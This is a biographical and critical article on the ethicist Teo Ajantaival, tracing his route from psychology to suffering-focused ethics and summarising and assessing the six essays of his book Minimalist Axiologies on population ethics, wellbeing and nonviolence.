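# Teo Ajantaival: career, work at the Center for Reducing Suffering, and main publications

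## Education and the route to suffering-focused ethics, 2011 to 2020

Teo Ajantaival is a writer on ethics who trained in psychology in Finland and joined the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a small donor-funded nonprofit, as a researcher in 2021. His main work is *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024), a collection of six essays on whether creating good things can ever make up for suffering elsewhere. He thinks it cannot, but much of his writing tries to show that people who agree still have strong reasons to protect ordinary lives, friendships and pleasures.

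He published the essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. A minority in the movement hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give the highest priority to reducing suffering. Some of them think happiness also matters, though less urgently than severe suffering, while others think it has no weight of its own against suffering.

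Negative utilitarianism, the best-known suffering-focused view, holds that the right act is the one that minimizes total suffering. It has a bad reputation, mainly because a world with no sentient beings contains no suffering. The Finnish philosopher Matti Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, gives the traditional rebuttal as the charge that negative utilitarianism morally requires us to end all sentient life. Häyry responds by rebuilding the theory on needs instead of pleasure and pain.

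An axiology is a theory of value that ranks outcomes as better or worse but leaves open what anyone should do. Negative utilitarianism combines an axiology (less suffering is better, and nothing else counts) with a rule for action (always bring about the best outcome available). A person can accept the axiology but reject the rule, for instance because they think killing is wrong whatever its consequences. In 2019 Ajantaival was asking people about negative utilitarianism as a whole, including the rule. In his later essays he mostly defends the axiology, in a wider form that he calls "minimalist". In *Varieties of minimalist moral views* (2023) he explains that on such views "better" means only less of what is bad, whether that is suffering, violence or something else.

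### Degrees and the psychedelic research association

According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's team page, Ajantaival earned his psychology degrees at the University of Helsinki, with minors in computer science, statistics, cognitive science, mathematics and analytic philosophy. His Effective Altruism Forum profile lists the same minors and specifies the degrees as a BA and an MA. Neither biography gives years or the subject of his master's thesis.

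Ajantaival had finished his master's degree by February 2019, according to a remark he made in the online discussion described below, which is the best evidence of the date. He had skipped the clinical internship to concentrate on research. For a time he had considered devoting himself to the treatment of acute pain, but he decided that he would be more useful doing theoretical work, which could reach further than treating patients one at a time. This brief explanation is the only one he has given for his move from psychology to ethics.

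Ajantaival remained interested in psychology. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, his research there dealt mainly with the psychological side of suffering-focused ethics and the need for caution when drawing practical conclusions from abstract formal models. The second interest is perhaps a little surprising given his minors in mathematics, statistics and computer science, though people who have built formal models may be quicker to distrust them. Both interests were already visible in 2019.

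According to the same team page, Ajantaival also co-founded the Finnish Association for Psychedelic Research and used to chair its board. Blossom's directory entry, *Finnish Association for Psychedelic Studies*, gives 2016 as the founding year and describes a multidisciplinary association that promotes psychedelic research and accessible, research-based information. The association publishes a journal, according to Acta Psychedelica's *Contact* page. Ajantaival's years as chair are unclear. The MIND Foundation's profile of Samuli Kangaslampi, a psychologist at Tampere University, names Kangaslampi as the current chair. The profile is undated but links to a talk from 2021, so Ajantaival had probably left the post by some point in or after that year. Nothing suggests that the association led him to his ethical views, and he does not mention it in the book's acknowledgments, where he names many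 people and groups that influenced him.

### David Pearce and the suffering-focused community

Those acknowledgments are the main source for how Ajantaival came to the subject. He thanks the philosopher David Pearce for decades of work on "impartial compassion for all sentient beings", and recalls first finding Pearce's writings online in 2011. He believes that encountering them "planted the first seeds" of his own and many other people's decision to make a career of reducing suffering. He wrote this from memory some thirteen years later and hedges it, but it fits the preface, where he mentions 13 years of following discussions on these topics.

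Pearce is a British philosopher best known for *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto he put online in the mid-1990s. It argues that humanity should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in humans and all other animals. Pearce holds that pain evolved because it helped genes spread, and that a species able to rewrite genomes has no reason to keep it. He answers the worry that creatures without pain would have nothing to guide their behaviour by arguing that differences in well-being could guide it instead. An animal could avoid a fire, for example, because it feels less wonderful near the flames. Pearce is also a negative utilitarian, but someone who values happiness for its own sake could accept nearly all of his programme.

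Ajantaival left much of this out of his own work. None of the six essays is about genetic engineering or the redesign of nervous systems. He credits Pearce with the compassion and its scope, but his own questions are about what makes one outcome better than another, and whether a good experience in one place can cancel a terrible one somewhere else. He thanks Pearce, among others, for comments on drafts of the essays, along with Brian Tomasik, another prolific writer on suffering and an advisor to CRS.

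Ajantaival writes in the acknowledgments that he first met many people from the wider suffering-focused community at a networking event held by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing very large amounts of suffering in the future. He does not give the event's date or place. His wording suggests that he had followed the subject mostly as a reader until then.

Ajantaival has not said how or when he came to the effective altruism movement. His reading of Pearce in 2011 doesn't establish this, because Pearce's work predates the movement. Neither biography lists any paid work before CRS. The earliest dated item on his forum profile is a question from 12 February 2019.

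### "Why do you reject negative utilitarianism?"

Anyone who defended negative utilitarianism on the forum in 2019 started at a disadvantage, because effective altruists already had a standard text on the subject, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. Ord was surprised that some friends in the movement identified with the view, since mainstream philosophers treated it as a non-starter and none, as far as Ord knew, had ever supported it. CRS later published a long reply, *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, which cites the philosopher Joseph Mendola as having proposed a similar principle. It also makes the fairer point that Ord's remarks about the view's reputation have little bearing on the real issue, which is whether suffering and happiness weigh the same morally.

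Ajantaival asked people why they rejected negative utilitarianism, posting the question on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a site about rationality with many of the same readers. He proposed that suffering is the only thing that motivates us by itself, and that everything else we care about can be valued by its relation to suffering. A theory built this way has a single measure of value, so it doesn't have to compare things that have no shared measure, such as friendship and knowledge. He added that it was a straw man to describe negative utilitarians as people who don't value life or happiness. They value both as means of preventing suffering, and in practice this may lead them to protect life and happiness energetically. He also asked, apparently in earnest, whether anyone could teach him to see happy states as valuable for their own sake. He said that he enjoyed things but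 didn't see his enjoyment as valuable in itself.

The forum version received 11 comments. The LessWrong copy received 27, according to LessWrong's *Negative Utilitarianism* page, and had the longer arguments.

Rob Bensinger, a regular writer on LessWrong, replied bluntly that a theory on which only the taste of bananas matters would also be simple, and would fail for the same reason, because people care about other things. He cared about friendship, adventure and falling in love, and asked whether negative utilitarians thought this was a delusion. He called it an "incredibly, amazingly strong claim" that such things deserve no weight except through their effects on suffering. In a reply collected in *All of Teo Ajantaival's Comments + Replies*, Ajantaival accepted that description but stood by the claim. He argued that suffering, unlike the taste of bananas, was not an arbitrary choice, because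 it is the clearest case of something that everyone finds motivating in itself. He added that other values help people deal with suffering. Friendship helps them cope, science helps them predict harm, and respect for autonomy spares them the hopeless job of managing other people's suffering for them.

The list is good, and it roughly outlines the first essay he wrote at CRS. As an argument for negative utilitarianism, it has a gap, which a reply in the thread pointed out. Preferences, attention, memory and enjoyment are also connected to everything else in mental life, so someone could draw up a similar list to show that suffering matters because of its effect on our preferences. Even if friendship reduces suffering, there may be other reasons to want friends.

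The argument from a common currency has a related weakness. In another LessWrong comment, Ajantaival used the image of a pair of scales to argue that weighing two ultimate values against each other requires a shared dimension, which is then what really counts. Another commenter replied with an imaginary mind that wants games by default, food when its blood sugar is low and escape when it is in danger, and that freezes when it is both hungry and in danger. This mind settles its conflicts by switching from one goal to another, without a common scale. Ajantaival could say that this describes how a creature behaves and not how a reflective person should decide, and that seems right as far as it goes. But even if there has to be a single scale, that wouldn't explain why it should run only from bad to neutral. One answer to the original question treated happiness and suffering as the two ends of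 one measure, which is also a single currency, so simplicity alone can't decide between that theory and Ajantaival's.

On the forum, one commenter wanted a theory on which a universe with happy beings is strictly better than an empty one. Another participant pointed out that negative utilitarians needn't prefer the empty universe, since one whose inhabitants could never suffer would be exactly as good. The commenter agreed with this reading but still found it unsatisfying. The same worry appeared on LessWrong as a dilemma about a button that would end all life forever. If nobody pushes it, billions of people will have immensely long, happy lives without any suffering, except that the person at the button will feel a slight itch for a second or two. Anyone who counts only suffering seems bound to push it.

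Ajantaival wrote in the thread that he could not imagine pushing such a button, because he could not imagine knowing for certain that it worked. That is a sensible rule for living, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma or change the ranking of the two universes, because certainty is part of the set-up. He seems to have seen this. He had doubts about using negative utilitarianism in ordinary life, but wrote that he felt "very close" to it in theoretical cases where something else is supposed to outweigh extreme suffering.

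Ajantaival conceded the most on that point, to a respondent who had once been a negative utilitarian. Treating every pleasure as a mere means had made it hard for the respondent to enjoy anything. Torn between suppressing whatever did not reduce suffering and resisting that suppression, the respondent got little useful work done, and concluded that it was better to stop endorsing negative utilitarianism, even by its own standards. Ajantaival agreed that the theory in its present form might imply its own rejection, because people work better towards goals that don't constantly remind them of extreme suffering. He suggested replacing it with compassion, and with a good deal of humility whenever it starts to seem right to override what other people want.

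When Ajantaival closed the discussion, he told the respondents that he found their reasons fairly representative of the wider community's. This was a plausible guess, but the respondents were self-selected. He expected to move away from trying to rescue negative utilitarianism's reputation by linking it with compassion, the psychology of motivation and secular Buddhism. Instead, he would try to combine those three without it and see whether people found the result easier to relate to. Asked whether the answers had changed his mind about how simple value is, he said yes and no. He now saw that others would defend even their tastes and hobbies as valuable in themselves, but he still assigned independent positive value to nothing.

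He therefore stopped using the label but kept the axiology. In March 2022 he added a note to the old question that pointed readers to his essays as a defence of similar views. His forum profile has no posts between the question and the first of those essays, which appeared in May 2021.

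## Joining the Center for Reducing Suffering and the first two essays, 2021

According to the EA Forum (2020) page on the organisation, Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) in 2020 to study s-risks, which are risks of future suffering on a vastly greater scale than any on Earth so far. CRS's review of 2021 lists two new staff members, Ajantaival for research and Winston Oswald-Drummond for operations and outreach. The review gives no month for either appointment, but Ajantaival had probably started by May, when his first essay came out.

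CRS began 2021 with £5,062 and received £77,803 during the year, all of it from individual donors. It spent £81,477, of which £77,967 went on salaries, including four paid internships. Most of the rest went on legal fees. The £1,388 left at the end of the year would have covered less than a week of spending at the 2021 rate, though CRS expected to have about twice as much money in 2022.

Vinding, who has a mathematics degree from the University of Copenhagen, had already written several books. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), he devotes early chapters to the idea of happiness as the absence of suffering and to the claim that creating happiness is wrong when doing so brings about suffering. Ajantaival took up both ideas, and Vinding helped edit his essays. Baumann had been a quantitative trader at Jane Street Capital and had researched cooperative artificial intelligence at University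 College London. He later wrote *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), a book on preventing s-risks. Brian Tomasik, the group's adviser, had worked at Microsoft as a data scientist and had written more than 100 pieces on ethics, animal welfare and the far future.

Ajantaival was the psychologist among these colleagues. His brief also included caution about abstract formal models, such as the bar charts philosophers use to compare populations. These charts show how well each group fares but leave out everything its members do for anyone else. The Center for Reducing Suffering says he is also interested in the empirical basis of theories of value and motivation. His first essay is mostly about psychology, and his second is largely about what the bar charts omit.

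### The roles of ordinary good things

In *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics*, Ajantaival (2021) answers the common objection that putting the reduction of suffering first seems to leave no room for the enjoyable and enriching experiences people actually prioritize. A former negative utilitarian had described this problem from personal experience in the 2019 discussion.

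Most suffering-focused views allow that other things matter too, but Ajantaival doesn't rely on this easy answer. He assumes the purest version, on which other things are good only so far as they reduce suffering, a view he had proposed in 2019. He argues that even someone who believed this should care a great deal about autonomy, friendship and fun.

Philosophers usually call this kind of value "instrumental", a word Ajantaival distrusts. It suggests a tool, although a friendship can prevent misery without anyone using it for that purpose. It also suggests a lesser kind of value that intrinsic value can always override. He points out that both are on the same scale, so the suffering a thing prevents can easily exceed the suffering it contains. For example, a painful lesson may spare many people something much worse. He therefore writes about the "roles" and "relations" of things, and in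 later work mostly about relational value.

Autonomy is his most developed case. People have a strong need to make their own decisions, and frustrating that need can itself cause great suffering. Forcing people to be helpful also tends to provoke backlash, and rulers who claim to know better have often made life worse for everyone else. Because powerful people can easily abuse exceptions, Ajantaival recommends a high and consistent standard of autonomy for all beings capable of informed choice. Societies can then deal with harmful uses of freedom case by case, as criminal law already does.

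He argues that personal wellbeing matters because someone who works on terrible problems without rest may burn out and need years to recover, so enjoyment provides a safety margin. He also argues that people learn better when they aren't thinking about the ultimate purpose of what they learn. Children acquire social skills through play without knowing how they will use them years later, and adults can practise arguing with friends before they take positions in public. Community matters, in his view, because people whose own needs are unmet find it harder to care about strangers, and a project that will take many decades needs people who enjoy working together.

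Wild nature is a harder case for a purely suffering-focused view, which can seem to favour getting rid of ecosystems because many wild animals live short and painful lives. Ajantaival replies that most people's long-term plans depend on stable ecosystems, and that conflict over them could make civilisation more ruthless, which might cause far more suffering later. He would rather seek agreement on ways to help individual animals, and he worries about people spreading wild animal suffering to other planets.

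All these claims are about cause and effect, so they could be false. Ajantaival cites some psychological research, including a meta-analysis of the need for autonomy in the United States and East Asia, and another that found reading fiction slightly improves social understanding. But he doesn't try to measure how much suffering any of these goods prevents. He concludes that a suffering-focused person need not value them any less in practice, which is plausible for autonomy and community because they affect so many other people.

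It is less convincing for private enjoyment. Ajantaival himself says that at some point a person's wellbeing stops being the main limit on how much they can help, and that endless recreation has no value for its own sake. On the view he assumes, a retired gardener's happy afternoon is worth having only if it prevents suffering, including the gardener's own, whereas most people would say it is worth having even if it never helps anyone.

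### Minimalist and offsetting views

The second essay, *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives* (Ajantaival, 2021), published in November, is more theoretical. It begins with the difference between independent and relational value. A thing has independent value if it is good or bad in itself, and relational value if it is good or bad because of its effects on something else. A painkiller, for example, has only relational value.

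On an offsetting view, some things are independently good and others independently bad, and enough good can make up for any amount of bad. Classical utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, is the standard example. On a minimalist view, only bad things have independent value, so the best possible score is zero. Minimalists disagree about which things are bad. Ajantaival lists cravings, disturbances, pain, frustrated preferences and unmet needs, and connects them with Buddhist, Epicurean and more recent thinkers.

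In the preface to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024), Ajantaival notes that people had previously called minimalist views purely negative or purely suffering-focused. When a reader queried the word "minimalist", Ajantaival replied that it also fits in its other sense, because offsetting views add assumptions to those minimalists make. His reply is true, but it has the same weakness as his 2019 appeal to simplicity.

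The main argument for minimalism applies his 2019 point about a single measure of value to bliss and agony. "More bliss" and "less agony" can conflict, although they sound like one instruction. Walking north always takes a person away from the south, but a policy could create bliss for many people and agony for a few. Philosophers have never agreed on how to weigh one against the other. A minimalist asks only how much the bliss will reduce agony, which is a factual question, but still has to compare bad things with one another, such as a brief torture and a great many headaches.

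### Lives as isolated containers

Minimalism seems to imply that no life can be worth living, and Ajantaival thinks this is a large part of why population ethics, the study of choices that affect who will exist, has neglected it. He replies that the conclusion follows only if each life is an "isolated value-container", so that only the experiences inside it count. He argues that real lives are never isolated in this way, because people comfort their friends, raise children and invent medicines. The suffering they prevent in others can far outweigh what is bad in their own lives.

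When philosophers compare populations "all else being equal", they mean to consider lives in isolation, excluding any effect that the charts don't show. Ajantaival accepts this as a method but doubts that people can follow it. He suggests imagining a sealed black box with wonderful experiences inside and no effect on anything outside, and asking how good it would be to create one. A minimalist would say that creating one cannot be good at all. Many people would presumably still call it good, but the test at least keeps their feelings about friendship and usefulness out of the answer.

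He gives the same reply to an objection against the philosopher Christoph Fehige, who measures welfare by how few of a person's preferences go unsatisfied. On this theory, one year of life with every preference satisfied is better than a hundred years with all but one satisfied, which critics find absurd. Ajantaival answers that the longer life might be much more valuable once its effects on others are counted. If it had no such effects, he doesn't find it obviously wrong to prefer the single year, or even never having existed.

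A commenter on the forum version was not persuaded. The commenter argued that each member of a close community may have a life worth living in Ajantaival's sense, because the others would be worse off without them, but that the community as a whole is still worse than nothing, which the commenter found dispiriting. Ajantaival replied that a community can also do good beyond itself, for example by reducing factory farming or the risk of enormous suffering in the future. He also thought that offsetting views were dispiriting in their own way, because they make it a tragedy if humanity fails to fill the universe with happy lives.

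His first reply works for any particular community but not for all sentient beings taken together, because there is nobody outside that group to help. On a minimalist view, the whole of sentient life can at best be as good as an empty universe. Relational value explains why individual lives matter so much in practice, but it can't raise that limit.

Ajantaival tries to show that the limit is less alarming than it sounds. He says the minimalist aim is to minimise the expected amount of suffering over all time, and that it is a misconception to treat an empty world as the goal and accept any gamble to reach it. A violent attempt to end suffering would very probably make things worse, because it would destroy trust, discredit the cause and weaken the norms that protect people from one another. His main practical recommendation at the largest scale is for humanity to prioritise avoiding the worst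 futures over expanding into space.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

The essay's main case against offsetting views comes from population ethics. The philosopher Derek Parfit noticed that if more total welfare is always better, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than any given population of very happy people. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. If the barely good lives contain no suffering, as Parfit originally supposed, a minimalist considers both populations free of problems and equally good. If they contain some suffering, as most later writers assume, a minimalist prefers the smaller, happier population.

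The Very Repugnant Conclusion adds terrible lives to the larger population. Many offsetting views imply that a world with large numbers of people in torment can be better than one with only very happy people, if it also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Fehige had raised the problem by 1998, a few years before the 2003 paper that writers often cite as its source.

Some invented numbers illustrate how this happens. They treat every life with a positive score as free of suffering.

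| | World A | World Z |
|---|---|---|
| Good lives | 1,000 at +50 | 200,000 at +1 |
| Terrible lives | none | 1,000 at −100 |
| Offsetting sum | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimalist sum | 0 | −100,000 |

Someone who adds up the good and subtracts the bad must prefer World Z, even though a thousand people there live in torment. Its barely good lives add 200,000 points and the torment subtracts 100,000, which leaves twice World A's total. With these scores, Z is better if it has more than 150,000 barely good lives. If the torment were ten times worse, Z would still be better with more than 1,050,000 of them. A minimalist counts only the bad, so World A scores 0, Z scores −100,000, and the minimalist prefers A no matter how many barely good lives Z has.

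The same result follows if the small positive scores stand for knowledge, beauty or virtue instead of happiness, as long as enough of that good can outweigh any amount of suffering.

### Does the example show that good can't outweigh bad?

The commenter who found minimalism dispiriting also thought that the Very Repugnant Conclusion proved less than Ajantaival supposed. On this account, the conclusion is so hard to accept because a huge number of trivial benefits adds up to outweigh something dreadful, which is a separate issue from whether good can ever make up for bad. If 4,000 lives at +50 replace the 200,000 lives at +1 in the example, the total is unchanged and the same thousand people still suffer, but the benefits now consist of thousands of wonderful lives. The commenter expected many people to find this trade acceptable if there were enough wonderful lives. A minimalist has to reject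 it however many there are, and the commenter suspected that people would find this at least as strange.

Ajantaival replied that he had been arguing in the other direction. He worried about how much suffering people might accept once they allow separate goods to make up for it at all. If the future could contain astronomical numbers of happy beings, an offsetting view could justify also creating astronomical numbers of tormented ones, and the happier the happy lives were, the more torment they could justify. He wrote that he had once felt drawn to the classical utilitarian theory of value, until the idea of offsetting harm to some with separate good for others troubled him too much. He gave no date for this change, but by 2019 he assigned no independent value to happiness.

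He also doubted that common sense favours the trade, because people who imagine thousands of wonderful lives probably picture families and friends who do each other good, when they should picture lives sealed off from one another. He cited a small online survey in which more than 40 percent of respondents said they would refuse a single minute of extreme suffering in exchange for any number of extra happy years. This is some evidence that his view isn't eccentric, but a majority may still have been willing to accept the exchange. The question also concerned suffering within one's own life, which is different from making one person suffer so that others can be happy.

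The commenter was right that the Very Repugnant Conclusion counts against adding up welfare without limit, and that a person can reject it while still believing that great happiness sometimes outweighs suffering. Ajantaival's concern about scale is serious, but it will persuade mainly people who already doubt that happiness can make up for someone else's agony. Another reader in the thread, who shared this doubt, found the trade almost as horrible when the happy lives were intensely happy.

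The commenter also demanded a fair comparison, arguing that if minimalists may say that no number of pinpricks adds up to torture, then defenders of happiness may say that no number of trivial pleasures can outweigh torture, and they too escape the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Ajantaival answered that he had never seen anyone defend the corresponding claim about happiness, that some goods can outweigh any amount of harm. He asked for examples and offered to compare like with like in his next essay.

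## Answers to objections and the book, 2022 to 2024

Ajantaival spent most of the next two years answering several objections that his first two essays had left open. He published four more essays between May 2022 and November 2023, then collected all six in a book in July 2024.

### The empty world

In *Peacefulness, nonviolence, and experientialist minimalism* (May 2022), Ajantaival responds to the old objection about the empty world on behalf of the minimalists most vulnerable to it. They judge acts only by their consequences, consequences only by wellbeing, and wellbeing only by what beings experience. Minimalists who also count premature death or violated rights as bad can object that ending the world would involve a great deal of both, but those who count only experiences can't raise this objection to an instant and painless end.

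In *Minimalist Axiologies Series*, Ajantaival openly states that, in theory, any perfectly peaceful world would be ideal, including an empty one. He thinks it is misleading and needlessly divisive to present emptiness as what minimalists want, since far more people share the ideal of a world full of untroubled beings.

The theory implies that an empty world is better than any world containing suffering. In a case much like the button dilemma of 2019, Ajantaival imagines a paradise of blissful, meaningful lives, one of which includes a moment of slight discomfort. Under the theory, it would be better to end this world painlessly before that moment. He suspects that people resist this conclusion partly because they favour whatever already exists and judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. So he asks whether they would create the same world from nothing, knowing about the discomfort.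 This is a fair way to remove the bias, but many people would still happily create the paradise.

The philosopher Richard Y. Chappell raised a similar objection in a separate forum exchange, using the example of a blissful world in which one person stubs a toe. He said that practically every expert in moral philosophy rejects the view that such a world shouldn't exist. In the essay, Ajantaival accepts the implication and argues that the alternatives are worse. Classical utilitarians, for example, would have to give up an endless world of perfect contentment for a large enough world of intense bliss that ends in hell.

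A forum reader asked whether, on this view, a painless murder would be good for the victim, leaving aside its effects on everyone else. Vinding replied that the essay had overlooked some views, and took part of the blame because he had given extensive feedback on it. He said a person could hold that only experiences matter but that how bad an experience is depends on the rest of the life. For instance, years of painful effort might be worse if the person never reaches the goal. Ajantaival then added a note setting such views aside. Vinding also argued that views on which bliss can outweigh agony have their own ugly implication, that kidnappers do their victims a favour if they give them enough bliss before torturing them to death.

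Another reader brought up Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by who refused to help because the child's future would contain suffering would seem deranged. Vinding answered that minimalists have many reasons to save any real child, and that a classical utilitarian would also let an isolated child drown if the rest of its life would be slightly more bad than good. That is true, but the classical utilitarian says this only of children with more bad than good ahead. An experience-only minimalist has to say it of nearly every isolated child, because nearly all have more suffering ahead than the drowning itself would cause.

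Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the theoretical question was simple. If zero is the best possible score and an empty universe scores zero, nothing can be strictly better than creating one. He thought the only hard question was whether this should put people off the theory. Ajantaival agreed that the question about the empty world wasn't complex and apologised for being vague. He added that he also worried about endorsing the end of the near-perfect paradise, even in theory.

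In practice, he thinks minimalists should not try to empty the world. If only humans died, wild animals would keep suffering with nobody able to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again, or another civilisation could spread through space and cause more suffering than humans would have. A humanity capable of ending all suffering on Earth might also be able to prevent it elsewhere. He worries that people are drawn to complete solutions, and cites an experiment in which participants preferred saving 225 lives out of 300 to saving 230 out of 920. Ending all suffering on one planet could have the same appeal, even if preventing suffering from spreading beyond it would do far more good.

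The points about animals and other civilisations mainly show that the effects of human extinction are uncertain, which is weaker than showing that extinction would be bad. His case for nonviolence is stronger because it doesn't depend on guesses about other civilisations. He argues that people easily convince themselves that their circumstances are exceptional, so they should treat nonviolence as absolute in practice, even if their theory allows exceptions.

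### Trading mild suffering against severe suffering

In October 2022 Ajantaival made the like-for-like comparison he had offered in the 2021 forum discussion. In *Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant* (2022), he replies to the philosopher Mark Budolfson and the economist Dean Spears, who had argued that every plausible theory of population ethics implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion or something equally bad.

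In their extended version of the conclusion, the tiny benefits that make up for terrible lives can go to people who exist anyway. A theory might then approve of adding lives of torment if enough other people each became very slightly better off. Ajantaival concedes that some minimalists face a version of this problem, in which the benefits are tiny reductions in suffering. How serious that version is depends on how they add up suffering.

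On an Archimedean view, enough small harms always outweigh a large one. Suppose a policy spares 1,000,000 people one unit of discomfort each but imposes 100 units of suffering on each of 1,000 others. It removes 1,000,000 units and adds 100,000, so an Archimedean minimalist must consider it a net improvement of 900,000 units. The policy would break even with 100,000 beneficiaries. If each victim suffered a thousand times as much, it would be an improvement as long as it had more than 100 million beneficiaries.

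Luke Dawes, a reader of the book, thought this sort of trade meant adding bad lives to slightly reduce other people's unbearable suffering. Ajantaival corrected him, explaining that the added lives contain the unbearable suffering and the many are spared only mild discomfort, which makes the conclusion harsher than Dawes had thought. He added that minimalists can reject such trades by adopting a lexical view.

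On a lexical view, some harms take priority over any amount of lesser ones. If 100 units of suffering is unbearable and one unit is only unpleasant, no number of beneficiaries can justify the policy. But it is difficult to decide where to draw the line. If suffering becomes unbearable at exactly 90 units, a lexical minimalist must accept any number of people suffering at 89 to spare one person a moment at 90.

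Ajantaival therefore also describes lexical views with a range instead of a sharp line. For example, suffering below 60 could never add up to anything as bad as suffering above 90, while ordinary adding could still apply in between. This makes the jump less abrupt but does not remove it. If enough suffering at 59 could outweigh any amount at 61, enough at 61 could outweigh any amount at 89, and enough at 89 could outweigh any amount at 91, then enough at 59 would outweigh suffering at 91, which the view denies. So at least one of these steps has to fail, and defenders need to explain why. Ajantaival refers readers to Vinding and the philosopher Simon Knutsson for detailed versions.

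He then compares these views with offsetting ones. He objects to creating pleasure that nobody needed when this requires someone else's unbearable suffering, to counting a life full of agony as good because it contains slightly more bliss, and to letting trivial changes outweigh agony. Only the last objection applies to Archimedean minimalist views, and he thinks the best lexical minimalist views avoid all three. His most vivid example against offsetting views comes from *Comparing repugnant conclusions*, an earlier Center for Reducing Suffering essay by Vinding. In this example, an offsetting view could justify creating lives of maximal torment to make enough extremely happy people even happier.

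The comparison depends heavily on Ajantaival's choice not to count the refusal to create very happy lives as repugnant, which he bases on his 2021 argument about isolated lives. Someone who believes that happiness is good would probably rank that refusal as the most repugnant conclusion.

He also omits a middle position, that happiness is good in itself and can outweigh a stubbed toe but never torture. The lexical offsetting view in his comparison instead assumes that some amount of higher pleasure can outweigh unbearable suffering. The middle position avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion and all three of his complaints, and it still allows people to create the near-perfect paradise. It shares with lexical minimalism the problem of where to draw the line.

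### Wellbeing without independent goods

To rule out the middle position, Ajantaival needs some reason to think that happiness has no value of its own. He gives several in *Minimalist views of wellbeing* (2023). He says that many people who examine their pleasures closely find nothing in them that is the opposite of suffering in the way that plus five is the opposite of minus five. People who think they do find such an opposite may be mistaking relief from boredom or discomfort for something positive, or projecting the number line onto experiences that don't fit it.

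The rest of the essay, which he published in July, surveys what wellbeing could be if nothing counts as an independent good. According to the philosopher Daniel Breyer, wellbeing in the Pāli Buddhist tradition is the end of *dukkha*, a word that covers suffering and dissatisfaction. Epicureans distinguish the pleasure of removing a pain, as when a hungry person eats, from the contentment that follows when no pain is left. They regard that contentment as the highest pleasure.

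According to tranquilism, a view that Lukas Gloor developed from Buddhist and Epicurean ideas, an experience is bad when it involves a craving, meaning a felt need to change that experience. On this view, a pain that someone has no craving to end isn't bad in itself. Meditative calm, complete absorption in an activity and dreamless sleep are all considered as good as an experience can be, and more pleasure would not improve them.

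Other minimalists look beyond experience. On Christoph Fehige's theory, an unsatisfied preference counts against a life even if the person never notices. Peter Singer wrote in 1980 that creating a preference and then satisfying it "gains us nothing", although he has since moved towards classical utilitarianism. Minimalists can also keep a conventional list of the things that make a life go well, such as knowledge and autonomy, and treat ignorance and coercion as the things to avoid. On these broader views, an early death can be bad for the person who dies because it frustrates preferences or ruins a life's projects, whereas it generally can't be on views based only on experience.

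The argument from introspection is the weakest part of Ajantaival's case, since people who find their joys clearly positive have the same kind of evidence. In a forum discussion about a solitary monk, he mentioned meditators who say they can produce pleasure at will but prefer unexcited contentment. Another participant thought that this contentment might be the better feeling, and that a person with no suffering could still gain from feeling more love or meaning. The meditators' preference is evidence against judging how good an experience is by its intensity, but it doesn't show that the best experiences are merely free of trouble.

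Samuel Dupret, another reader, asked how these theories would work with existing measures of wellbeing. Ajantaival suggested reading the data as showing which states are better or worse, without assuming a positive scale. He admitted that extra years of life would be a challenge, because they aren't good in themselves under views based only on experience, so their effects on others would have to be estimated.

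### Killing and other absurd acts

Ajantaival wrote the last of the six essays, *Varieties of minimalist moral views*, to answer the objection that minimalists should murder people, or let them die, to spare them future suffering. He quotes Toby Ord's version, in which negative utilitarianism implies that the best healthcare system is typically the one that saves the fewest lives, and that countries should therefore copy failed states such as North Korea.

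His main answer is that minimalists can combine their axiology with many rules for action. A minimalist can be a virtue ethicist, and a kind and honest person wouldn't murder innocent people. A minimalist can also believe in inviolable rights, or in rules that reasonable people would agree to live under. Such combinations needn't be eccentric, since only about a fifth of the 1,741 English-speaking philosophers in a 2020 survey favoured consequentialism exclusively.

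Some consequentialists can answer that violence or premature death is bad in itself. Ajantaival argues that the others should follow rules that have generally worked well and save detailed calculation for rare, high-stakes cases. A society that permitted killing would become more hostile and less able to cooperate, so a rule against it prevents more suffering than it allows.

One reader thought that each of these theories would have its own grim minimalist version. A virtuous negative utilitarian might see killing as an act of mercy, and a society of them might agree on mass suicide. Ajantaival replied that the reader had taken the essay as a defence of negative utilitarianism, which he had mentioned only in a footnote. He argued that a virtue ethicist who approves of killing whenever it reduces suffering is using virtue merely as a tool of negative utilitarianism, and that a real virtue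 ethicist has reasons against cruelty and betrayal that don't depend on how anyone's experiences turn out.

The distinction is sound, but it helps only minimalists who actually hold those other theories. Anyone who judges acts purely by their effects on experience has to rely on the argument about rules, which works only if killing causes more suffering than it prevents.

### The 2024 book

Ajantaival revised the essays in 2024 and arranged them by subject, so the first essay he wrote became the last chapter.

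| Essay | First published | Chapter |
|---|---|---|
| *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics* | May 2021 | 6 |
| *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives* | November 2021 | 3 |
| *Peacefulness, nonviolence, and experientialist minimalism* | May 2022 | 5 |
| *Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant* | October 2022 | 4 |
| *Minimalist views of wellbeing* | July 2023 | 1 |
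| *Varieties of minimalist moral views* | November 2023 | 2 |

Ajantaival published the book independently, under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it with credit, and offered free electronic editions alongside the paperback. Vinding edited the book, and Ajantaival says he owes a dozen of its paragraphs directly to Vinding, but doesn't say which ones. Vinding also guided the essay on repugnant conclusions and suggested several of the thought experiments in the essay on the empty world.

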